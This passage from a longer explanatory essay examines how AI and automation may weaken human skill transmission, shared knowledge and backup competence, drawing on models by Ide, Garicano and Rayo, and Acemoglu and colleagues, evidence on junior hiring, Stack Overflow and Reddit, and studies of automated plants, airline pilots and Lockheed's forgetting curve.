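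Ide illustrates the model with N = 2.7 and I = 1, so each expert needs 1.7 beginners, or 17 for every ten experts. There are only as many beginners as experts, so only the best 59% of experts can find staff. The others produce nothing and teach nobody. The next generation therefore inherits only the skills of the top 59%, and the same selection then happens again. In the long run, output is multiplied each period by:

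1 + g = (N − I)^θ

Here g is the growth rate and N − I is the number of beginners per expert. The exponent θ, between 0 and 1, measures how common exceptional skill is. At Ide's value of 0.5, for every hundred experts above some high level of skill, 25 are above twice that level. At 0.25, only about 6 would be. With 1.7 beginners per expert and a θ of 0.5, output grows by about 30% a period. Ide's discount factor is 0.96¹⁰ per period, which suggests that a period is about ten years and that growth is about 2.7% a year. He chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

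This growth comes from the spread of good practice. In the basic version of the model, nobody ever becomes more skilled than the best experts were at the start, so it describes how quickly people catch up with the technological frontier rather than how the frontier moves. Ide shows that the same growth can occur if people with limited skill keep drawing new ideas from an unlimited pool, which is closer to invention. Both versions assume that production needs human experts.

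### Why beginners cannot pay for better teachers

A beginner who works for an excellent expert will earn more later, so she would accept lower pay now. But she has no savings, and a bank will not lend against skill it cannot verify or repossess. She can offer only her labour, and her wage cannot fall below zero. For places with the best experts, wages reach zero and more beginners want places than there are places. Ide suggests that this helps explain why the consulting firm McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants, though he grants that firms also reject people because they want the most able ones. The zero wage need not be literal, since a junior banker who works 100 hours a week also gives up a lot to be there.

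The best experts therefore receive less than their teaching is worth. When they decide whether to replace a beginner with a machine, they count the machine's extra output but only part of the future income that teaching the beginner would have created.

### An automation shock, step by step

Suppose machines learn to do another 0.5 units of routine tasks and are twice as productive as beginners at them. Each existing team immediately produces 41% more. Each expert now needs 1.2 beginners instead of 1.7, which frees 29% of beginners to work for weaker experts who previously had no staff. As a result, 83% of experts now produce something. This adds another 19% to output, for a total gain of 68%.

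The cost comes a generation later. The 29% who moved have learned from people who would otherwise have taught nobody, and they go on to pass lower skill to beginners of their own. The growth factor falls from 1.30 to the square root of 1.2, or about 1.10. If Δ (delta) is the extra amount of automation, m and h are the productivity of machines and beginners, and s is the number of periods since the shock, output relative to the path without it is:

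(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N−I))^(−(1−θ)) × (1 − Δ/(N−I))^(θs)

With Ide's numbers, this is 1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84^s. In the table, output without the shock is set to 1 in the period when the shock arrives.

| Periods since the shock | Output without it | Output with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.84 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 2.21 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 2.89 | 2.42 | 0.84 |

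In the third period, or after about thirty years if a period lasts ten, output becomes slightly lower than it would have been without automation. Every beginner has a job throughout, and nobody sees output fall. People see a boom and then growth of 10% a period, but they can't observe the 30% growth they would otherwise have had.

When output falls behind depends heavily on the chosen numbers. It would happen in the sixth period if machines were five times as productive as beginners, but in the second if they were only 10% more productive.

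Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much later generations count. Suppose income counts for 4% less with each year of delay, as Ide's discount factor implies, and machines cost almost nothing. In this example, automation lowers the combined income of all generations by about 18%. At 5% a year, the same automation would raise it by about 7%.

Growth slows here without enfeeblement, because experts in the automated economy still become more skilled every period. But growth would stop if machines took over only 0.7 units instead of 0.5, because each expert would then need only one beginner and every expert would teach. Beyond that point, some beginners would have no expert to learn from.

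### What could reverse the result

Automation could also let the best experts teach more beginners, if it freed enough of their time to run extra projects. Ide's extended version replaces N − I in the growth formula with the total number of beginners an expert supervises across all projects. If machines needed no supervision, and halving the beginners' share of a project cut the expert's supervision time by three-quarters, she could run four projects with half as many beginners in each and teach twice as many people overall. If supervision time per project fell only by half, she could run two projects and would teach the same number as before. If she also had to check the machines' work, she would teach fewer. The result therefore depends on how much checking AI requires, which also limits the software engineers who review its code.

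Another exception is work that teaches nothing. If a junior lawyer spends half her time renumbering clauses, a machine can take that over without reducing what she learns. But Ide quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that apprentices absorb rules their masters follow without knowing it. If Polanyi is right, neither apprentices nor masters can be sure which tasks teach nothing.

Technology can also create new work for beginners. In Ide's example, if 0.5 units of valuable new tasks that only people can do replace 0.5 units that machines used to do, each expert needs 2.2 beginners and the growth factor rises to 1.48. David Autor and colleagues estimate that 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles introduced since 1940. It is unknown whether AI will create new tasks for people faster than it learns to do them.

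Ide may also overstate the loss by assuming that beginners inherit all of their teacher's skill. An expert with fewer beginners can give each of them more attention. Software might also do some of the teaching. The assistant for customer-support workers seems to have done so, and Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, describes it as spreading experts' tacit knowledge and best practices to novices. If AI could do the same for surgeons or chip designers, access to the best human teachers would matter much less. But a surgeon's hardest cases, unlike routine support questions, may be rare in the data the software learned from.

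### Whether experts will still take apprentices

Ide assumes that experts still need beginners and works out who gets them. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo ask whether training a beginner would still be profitable. Their earlier paper, *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013), models a beginner who has no cash, pays the expert with what he produces during training, and can leave at any time with whatever he has learned. The expert therefore has to hold back some knowledge to give the beginner a reason to stay.

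Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to this bargain. AI does the simplest tasks almost for free, so a beginner who can do only those tasks has nothing to offer in return for training. But AI may also make trained people more productive, which gives the beginner more to learn and more to offer later in training. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) quotes Rayo calling this a race between the two effects. Garicano and Rayo compare the effects using the "expertise leverage ratio", which is roughly the value of what a fully trained person produces with AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. They find that training is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI when the ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.72).

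A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Let X be a fully trained person's yearly output, and r the rate at which people discount future income. An apprentice with t years of training left will stay only if finishing is worth at least as much to her as leaving now, so her current output can be no higher than X × e^(−rt). The expert keeps this output during training. Over an apprenticeship of T years, its total value at the outset is T × X × e^(−rT), which is largest when T = 1/r. At that length, the expert immediately teaches the apprentice enough to produce X/e, or 37% of full output. AI that produces less than 37% of X therefore replaces only work she would never have done during the most profitable apprenticeship.

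At a discount rate of 10%, the most profitable apprenticeship lasts ten years. If AI alone produces half of what a trained person does, so that the ratio is 2, training shrinks to about seven years, but the expert's gain falls by only 6%. If the ratio is 1.2, training lasts less than two years and the gain falls by 59%. In this version, training starts to shorten once the ratio falls below e, but the expert's loss stays small at first. How soon training stops depends on what it costs to take on a beginner. Garicano warns that collapse is most likely where those costs are high.

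High future wages for skills that machines lack would not be enough to fix this, because a beginner cannot borrow against those wages and her employer may not profit from training her. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano cites the economist Gary Becker's argument that firms won't pay to teach general skills because rivals can hire the trained worker away. Law firms have avoided this problem by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, which pays for the training as it happens. Without that income, someone else has to pay. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training. Ide also suggests subsidizing junior jobs, but only those that offer access to good mentors, since his model has no shortage of junior jobs.

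### What has happened to entry-level jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could plausibly take on. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

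Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses. Even in the most exposed group of occupations, employment across all ages grew by about 4%. Young workers in exposed jobs have not been leaving or losing them more often, so the gap among the young comes from reduced hiring. This may be especially bad for passing on skill, because people who are never hired don't even start learning from experienced colleagues. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, which fits the distinction in both models between replacing beginners and making them more useful.

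It is much less certain that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it did. By their measure, higher interest rates explain almost none of it, and excluding technology firms changes it little. Education explains more of it, since employment of young workers fell about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, but only 9 points more after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces the difference to 8 points, which could be due to chance. However, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's real effect.

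The sample may also exaggerate the problem. It follows only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, which tend to be large. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2, and possibly zero, in a national survey. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, so some of their later decline was a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this return was complete by late 2022, while the decline continued for more than three years.

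The main rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examine 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that blaming AI is premature, because the occupations it affects are largely the ones people can do from home. According to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining*, they find that the falling share of beginners among new hires follows remote and hybrid work more closely than AI. The timing supports them, since the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out. In a study of pay by the economist Joshua Mask, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026),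 new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, while exposure to AI had no consistent negative effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP payroll records and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. They also found a gap in jobs that people cannot do from home. The disagreement seems to come from Lambert and Schindler's use of online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, and neither side has an experiment that would settle it.

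If remote work is to blame for weak junior hiring, AI is less at fault, but the worry about lost teaching becomes stronger. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame for weak junior* (2026) explains that beginners need more supervision and build skills by watching senior colleagues, which is harder from home. Ide cites Natalia Emanuel and colleagues' study of office closures and reopenings at a large American company. Young engineers who sat near experienced ones received more feedback and later wrote better code. This supports his premise that people learn by working beside experts, whatever has happened to hiring.

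### Who learns from whom

None of this evidence tracks where the young people who were not hired ended up, or how good their teachers were. Ide has only press reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. Employment figures don't measure the quality of training. A 19% shortfall might do almost no harm to future skill if beginners would have learned very little in the missing jobs. If beginners had instead moved from the best firms to mediocre ones, the figures would show no shortfall even though the slowdown in Ide's model had already begun.

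There is better evidence that a first job has lasting effects. Paul Oyer found in 2006 that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and did less productive research for years afterwards. This is one of the few results about people who produce new knowledge, so it bears on upper-tail skill. Jaime Arellano-Bover found that people who entered work in bad times had lower skills as adults, despite spending longer in education, and linked this to less access to large firms, where young workers' skills grow faster. But these setbacks came from recessions, which end after a few years, whereas the positions beginners lose to automation may never return.

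To test Ide's mechanism, researchers would have to record which experts beginners worked with before and after firms adopted AI, then measure the beginners' skill without AI years later. They would also need to know whether the best experts were supervising more or fewer people. Most workers now aged 22 to 25 will not train others until the 2030s, so even a study that began today would take about a decade to show whether they had less skill to pass on.

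## Loss of shared knowledge when people stop learning for themselves

Ide's model describes how skill passes from one person to another. People also rely on general knowledge that a whole community shares, such as how a disease spreads or why a common type of pump fails. Much of it comes from people who were only trying to solve their own problems. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens to this knowledge if AI solves those problems instead.

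When a doctor works out what is wrong with a puzzling patient, she also learns something small about medicine that other doctors can use. Her contribution is far too small to affect her own work, but thousands like it keep the field up to date. If AI gives her a good diagnosis, she has less reason to work it out herself, and medicine loses that contribution.

The results depend on two assumptions. First, people need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own case, so a precise list of a patient's symptoms is useless to someone who doesn't know what the symptoms mean. Second, in the baseline model, AI advises people about their own cases but doesn't discover general knowledge.

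### How the stock of general knowledge changes

The stock changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/X(next) = Σ² + 1/(X + c)

X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community can estimate the facts that everyone needs. The variance of that estimate is 1/X, so a larger X means a smaller error. People's learning during the period adds c to X, which reduces the variance to 1/(X + c). The size of c depends on how much effort each person makes and how many people pool their results. Knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, for example when a new disease appears, and this adds Σ² (sigma squared) to the variance. X can therefore never exceed 1/Σ², however much people learn.

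Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and the inflow is 5. A stock X of 5 then stays constant. Learning raises X to 10, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.1. Change in the world adds another 0.1, and the total of 0.2 corresponds to a stock of 5 again. If the inflow halves permanently to 2.5, the stock falls to 4.3, then to 4.0, and settles near 3.9.

The practical loss is even smaller. Acemoglu and colleagues count general knowledge as good enough when the community's estimate is within one unit of the truth. The estimate has a 97% chance of being that close when X is 5 and a 95% chance when X is 3.9. Even if the inflow fell by 90%, to 0.5, X would settle at 2 and the chance would be 84%.

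The decline levels off because a community that knows less has less to lose when the world changes, so a smaller stock of knowledge takes much less effort to maintain. Keeping the stock X at 5 takes an inflow of 5, but keeping it at 2 takes only 0.5, and keeping it at 1 takes about 0.11.

### When a decline becomes a collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "knowledge collapse" for the stock of shared knowledge shrinking towards zero. For this to happen, effort therefore has to keep falling as the stock falls, rather than drop just once, and it has to fall faster than the upkeep the stock needs.

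In their model, people put less effort into learning as the stock of shared knowledge shrinks, because shared knowledge makes what they learn for themselves more useful. A doctor gains less from studying her patient closely if medical knowledge no longer helps her interpret what she sees. How much less she studies depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its private reward falls by 1%.

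The critical value for the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward is 4. When the stock of shared knowledge, X, is close to zero, the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, while the upkeep is proportional to X squared. If X falls to a hundredth of its level, the reward falls to a tenth and the upkeep to a ten-thousandth. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls to a hundredth, which is more than enough to rebuild the stock. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to a hundred-thousandth, which is too little, so the stock keeps shrinking.

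Even with an elasticity above 4, general knowledge in a community that starts with plenty of it collapses only if AI advice is accurate enough. More accurate advice lowers the reward for effort, and past some threshold no positive stock of general knowledge is sustainable. The table gives the long-run stock for two elasticities, with a starting stock of 5. It makes the simplifying assumption that people's own effort supplies only a small part of what they know about their cases.

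| Cut in the reward for effort due to AI | Long-run X if the elasticity is 1 | Long-run X if the elasticity is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 4.2 | 0 |

With the higher elasticity, the threshold is a cut of about 35%. As AI improves, the stock declines steadily to about 1.6, and the next improvement destroys all of it. Someone watching the steady decline might expect that improvement to do only similar damage. A community can also collapse with less accurate AI if it starts with too little general knowledge to make learning worthwhile.

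An elasticity above 4 is extreme, however, because it means that halving the reward for learning would eliminate at least 94% of the effort people put into it. Someone who wants to fix a spreadsheet formula might well give up learning that readily, but people who chose to become engineers or doctors seem less likely to.

### Why better advice can leave later users worse off

Suppose a job succeeds only if general knowledge is good enough and the user judges her own case correctly. Before AI, general knowledge is good enough 97% of the time and the user judges correctly 68% of the time, so 67% of jobs succeed. AI raises the user's chance of judging correctly to 78%, and the success rate immediately rises to 76%.

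That much help also cuts the reward for effort by 36%, which is just past the threshold if the elasticity is 5. As general knowledge shrinks, the success rate drops back to 67% after four periods and 60% after ten, and eventually approaches zero. Yet nobody would gain by refusing the advice. Doing so after ten periods would lower a user's chance of success from 60% to about 52%. The harm comes from everyone's earlier decisions to learn less, and no single person could have prevented it.

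If the elasticity were 1, the same AI would benefit everyone. The stock would settle at about 4.2 and 75% of jobs would succeed, a lasting gain over the original 67%. But even then, more accurate advice can eventually do harm, as the next table shows. It gives the long-run results for more accurate AIs, with the elasticity still at 1.

| User judges her own case correctly | General knowledge is good enough | Job succeeds |
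|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 97% | 67% |
| 78% | 96% | 75% |
| 92% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 84% | 80% |
| 97% | 77% | 75% |
| 99.5% | 53% | 53% |

Success peaks at an intermediate accuracy because early improvements correct many mistakes about individual cases, while later ones correct few and displace general knowledge that has become scarce and so more valuable. The table leaves out the effort people save, which would make accurate advice look somewhat better. Acemoglu and colleagues include the saved effort and, under a mild technical condition, still find that long-run welfare falls once advice is accurate enough.

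### Better pooling and limits on accuracy

In the main model, welfare always improves when people share what they learn more widely. If twice as many people pool their results, the same effort from each adds twice as much to the stock of shared knowledge, and the larger stock encourages everyone to learn more. Wider sharing also protects against AI, but this protection grows slowly. In very large communities, the AI accuracy at which knowledge collapses rises only with the logarithm of the number of people pooling, so a community would have to grow from a thousand members to a million to withstand AI that is about twice as accurate.

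AI could improve pooling, for example by turning scattered reports into a summary everyone can find. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model and find that the stock of shared knowledge still tends to zero as advice improves, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort. For each extra unit of accuracy, pooling would have to improve by about 65% with an elasticity of 1, and become about twelve times as effective with an elasticity of 5. In the example, one extra unit is enough to take a user from 68% to 84% on her own case.

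Pooling knowledge through AI also has problems that the main model leaves out. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting those beliefs reliably improves learning across many kinds of community. Separate systems trained on local or specialized data do improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. A single chatbot that everyone uses may therefore be a poor substitute for many separate professional societies.

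The more controversial proposal is to make AI advice less accurate on purpose. A regulator would first suppress all AI advice, so that people had to learn for themselves and rebuild the stock of shared knowledge. It would then allow advice again, but add enough random error to keep its accuracy at the level that maximizes long-run welfare. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls this level the "sweet spot".

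This would be hard to carry out. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that no developer wants to degrade its own product, and that countries ahead in AI would have little interest in an international cap. They think limits within particular professions are more realistic, since some professions already restrict what advice people may give.

The case for the policy is also weaker than the mathematics makes it look. Acemoglu and colleagues rank policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so any harm during the temporary ban doesn't count in their calculation, however many patients receive a worse diagnosis. The target accuracy may also be close to the level at which knowledge collapses. In very large communities where collapse is possible, the best accuracy is more than 80% of that level, and nobody has measured either one. And the ban works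 only if the community still has enough general knowledge to recover without AI.

### Evidence from Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best-documented fall in shared learning is on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions and anyone can search the answers. The site fits the model well because a programmer who has fixed a bug gains little from explaining the fix to strangers. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues, who found that activity fell about 25% relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), posts about the most widely used languages fell most, and newer users left while more experienced contributors stayed active.

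The decline has since become much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than two million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, new questions were about 80% below their earlier trend. In the example above, an 80% cut in the inflow would lower X from 5 to about 2.7, and the chance that general knowledge is good enough from 97% to 90%.

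The mix of questions also changed. Among questions about the language Python, basic ones fell from 33.5% to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Han and colleagues conclude that easy knowledge is eroding first and that more complex knowledge persists. This is partly reassuring, since the site already has answers to most basic questions and repeating them would add little. But the number of advanced questions may still have declined. If Python questions also fell by 80% against their trend, advanced ones fell by roughly 28% and basic ones by 96%. Han and colleagues also worry that beginners are losing the easy problems they used to start on.

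AI probably did not cause all of this. Han and colleagues compare the site with its own past, so their estimate includes anything else that changed after 2022. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) describes a smaller sister site for programmers who use the Ethereum blockchain. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.4 hours to 12.8. But the share of accepted answers written by users with the highest reputation scores had fallen from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. Most of that drop came before ChatGPT, so something else was already driving the experts away.

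Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, does not fit the pattern. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice, such as help with law or computer problems, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posting in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts increased too little to hide a decline as large as the 8.3% that an earlier study had found on Reddit.

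Ibrahim and Zaki also applied their method to 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing at different rates. This is a good reason to distrust estimated declines of 8% or 14%, but a weaker reason to dismiss an 80% drop. Their main comparison is also limited to ChatGPT's first months, when fewer people used it.

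The evidence for Wikipedia is thinner. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that two of them co-wrote as evidence that people read and write fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Han and colleagues say growth in views and edits has stagnated, especially for such content, while Ibrahim and Zaki describe the 2025 study's effects on contributions as bounded. None of them gives a figure. These findings are consistent with the direction the model predicts, but they are weak evidence of a large effect.

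Even if posting has really declined, learning may have declined less. Programmers may still work out difficult problems and discuss them in company chats, as Kallel and El Louadi note. In the model, this would still do harm, because only pooled learning adds to the stock of knowledge, but it would be easier to reverse than a loss of learning, because the knowledge would still exist. AI companies that train on private conversations might pool some of it, though the result would belong to the company and might never become public.

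### People who keep learning for other reasons

In the model, everyone lives for one period and learns only for personal benefit. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities include older people who have spent decades acquiring knowledge and want to pass it on. She calls them grandmothers, after research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues on why people live so long after having children. AI does not remove the grandmothers' reason for teaching, so they keep adding to the stock of shared knowledge when younger people stop learning, and the stock can no longer fall to zero.

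The equation supports her, and it takes few such people. When Σ² is 0.1, an inflow of 0.5, a tenth of the original, keeps X at 2. An inflow of 0.05 keeps X at about 0.7, which still gives a 59% chance that general knowledge is good enough.

But today's grandmothers once had to learn what they know, so Robbins's inflow lasts only if some of each generation's reasons to learn, such as curiosity, professional pride or a licensing exam, are not weakened by AI. Acemoglu and colleagues say that medical training requirements, for example, make effort less elastic, so they and Robbins disagree partly about how common such reasons are.

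Kallel and El Louadi make the related objection that people often repeat the result without its conditions. Soon after the paper appeared, posts on social media claimed that AI was mathematically certain to destroy human knowledge. The paper does not prove this, and nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends, which probably varies a lot between fields. Engineers and doctors have licences and reputations to protect, while nobody checks whether a casual user has understood an answer. People may also spend the time AI saves on harder problems and publish what they find, in which case general knowledge could grow.

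To find out, Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and counting what their members contribute to shared knowledge. This would be useful, but it would not show whether the elasticity is above 4, because their elasticity measures how effort responds to the accuracy of AI, and the condition for collapse concerns how effort responds to its reward. They also accept that such comparisons capture short-term reactions, while a collapse would depend on how people behave over decades.

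They also propose checking whether AI advice gets worse as general knowledge shrinks. That would test their own version of the model, in which AI depends on the shared stock of knowledge. In the original equations, the advice stays just as accurate but people lose the knowledge they need to use it, so tests of the AI would not reveal the collapse.

### When AI adds to general knowledge

The assumption most at odds with current technology is that AI discovers no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi's main counterexample is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to any biologist, and AI-produced mathematics is another. Acemoglu and colleagues address this in an extension, in which machines add a fixed amount s to the inflow:

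1/X(next) = Σ² + 1/(X + c + s)

The stock can no longer fall to zero. In the example, if people contributed nothing and s were 0.5, X would settle at 2. If s were 5, machines alone could keep X at 5. The machines' discoveries would also encourage people to learn, because knowing your own case is more useful when general knowledge is good.

For any fixed s, more accurate advice lowers the stock. But the advances that improve AI's advice may also improve its research, so s is unlikely to stay fixed. The stock then grows or shrinks depending on which effect is larger, and this may differ between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues expect machine discoveries to be most reliable where software can check them, as in games and formal proofs. Where checking is slow, AI may train on its own mistakes. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually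 lose the rare cases in the original data.

If AI comes to do most research, the baseline model will no longer describe the technological frontier well, because the frontier will no longer depend on what people learn while solving their own problems. The model may still describe well what people understand. It uses X for both what the community has discovered and what its members can use, but these differ when machines make the discoveries. A new theory of disease helps a doctor interpret AI advice only if she learns the theory, and accurate advice about her patients gives her less reason to learn it.

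If the AI can also apply the theory to the patient without her, the first assumption fails too, because good decisions no longer require any human to have general knowledge. Human knowledge could then decline greatly without making treatment worse. Only human understanding would collapse, and it could keep collapsing while technology advanced rapidly.

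## Fragility when machines fail or conditions change

People can get by without understanding their machines as long as the machines work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens when machines fail, mainly in industrial plants where a computer runs the process in normal conditions and a human operator takes over in abnormal ones. The operator therefore gets very little practice at running the plant, and only when it is hardest to run.

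A practised operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, but someone who has only watched for months may overshoot. He then cannot tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own correction. He takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual, yet he has little idea of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency may not allow that much time.

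Operators also cannot watch closely until they are needed, because even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

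More reliable machines make this problem worse, because operators who have to rescue a plant once in ten years get less practice than those who do it every week. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. If so, operators might handle failures well for a plant's first few decades and badly after that, even if the machines kept improving.

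### What airline pilots kept and lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that plans the route and tracks the plane's position. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and graded the pilots' performance.

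The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows pilots which way to steer, turned off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they went off course on only 1 of 48 assignments. They strayed from their assigned speed and altitude somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

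The pilots did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. None still practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but only one completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after aborting the landing.

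The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced faults. When one altimeter gave false readings, every pilot remarked on it, but five did not check the other altimeters, which were working. All five strayed from their assigned altitude. In the hardest test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

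Pilots who said their airline's training included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. Attention also seems to have mattered, since pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session set off the stall warning more often. Their thoughts wandered most when the autopilot was flying.

The study was small, and it cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost because nobody had given them the same tests earlier in their careers. The copilot was working for the researchers and had been told not to point out problems, which a real copilot would do. Hand-eye skills may also be less secure than the study suggests. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a manual landing approach and found significant differences in precision between groups with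 different amounts of practice and training. Casner and colleagues warn that their encouraging result applies only to pilots who first learned to fly by hand thoroughly. Airlines could lose this protection by shortening that early training, even if current pilots never got worse.

### Why average growth hides the danger

Suppose a society has a 1% chance each year of a long failure in the machines it depends on. The failure cuts that year's output by 20% if people have backup skills and by 80% if they don't. The expected yearly loss is then 0.2% of output with backup skills and 0.8% without them. Rapid growth would easily hide the difference of 0.6% of output.

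Now suppose that keeping up these skills takes time and money, so the society that does so grows by 2% a year and the one that doesn't grows by 3%. If both start with an output of 100, after 30 years the first produces 181 and the second 243. There is a 74% chance that no failure has happened by then, in which case the second society will seem to have chosen better. But if a failure comes in the thirtieth year, output drops to 145 in the first society and to 49 in the second, less than half its starting output.

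Averages also understate the harm, because losing 80% of output is probably more than four times as bad as losing 20%. Economists often assume that each halving of income does equal harm. On that assumption, a society without backup skill should be willing to pay about 1.4% of its output every year to have it, instead of the 0.6% based on average losses. Even 1.4% is less than a typical year's growth, so a government that watched only growth would have little reason to pay. As the inspector example showed, it is hard to tell from output figures whether people still have the skill.

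The same arithmetic can favour relying on machines. If better engineering cut the yearly chance of failure to 0.25%, a society without backup skill would lose 0.2% a year on average, the same as a skilled society with the less reliable machines. But it would be hard to confirm that the chance was so low. Failures at that rate come 400 years apart on average, so decades without one would be weak evidence.

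The example assumes the failure ends within a year. If it lasted longer, much would depend on how quickly people could relearn the work the machines had been doing.

### How organizations lose know-how

Factories provide some evidence on how fast know-how disappears. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Aircraft makers usually need fewer hours of labour per plane as they gain experience. Lockheed's hours per plane fell to 226,000 by the 112th plane, about a sixth of what the first had taken, but then began to rise.

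Benkard explains the rise by organizational forgetting, the idea that a firm's experience wears away unless it keeps producing:

experience next month = r × experience this month + planes built this month

Here r is the share of experience that survives each month. Benkard estimates r at 0.96, so only 61% survives a year. If a firm produces at a steady rate, its experience levels off at the equivalent of 25 months' production. He also finds that doubling a firm's experience cuts the hours needed per plane by 35 to 40%. On these figures, stopping production for a year would raise the hours per plane by about 36 to 43%. After a five-year stop, a plane would take roughly five or six times as many hours as before, though this extrapolates well beyond the data.

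This can happen even if no individual worker forgets anything. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, so it repeatedly laid people off and later trained others. Its union agreement let senior workers take junior workers' jobs during layoffs, so a single change could move as many as ten people into new positions. Experience with one model also transferred only partly to the next. Benkard estimates that two versions of the same aircraft shared about 70% of their production tasks, so a firm could lose some of its advantage just by changing the design.

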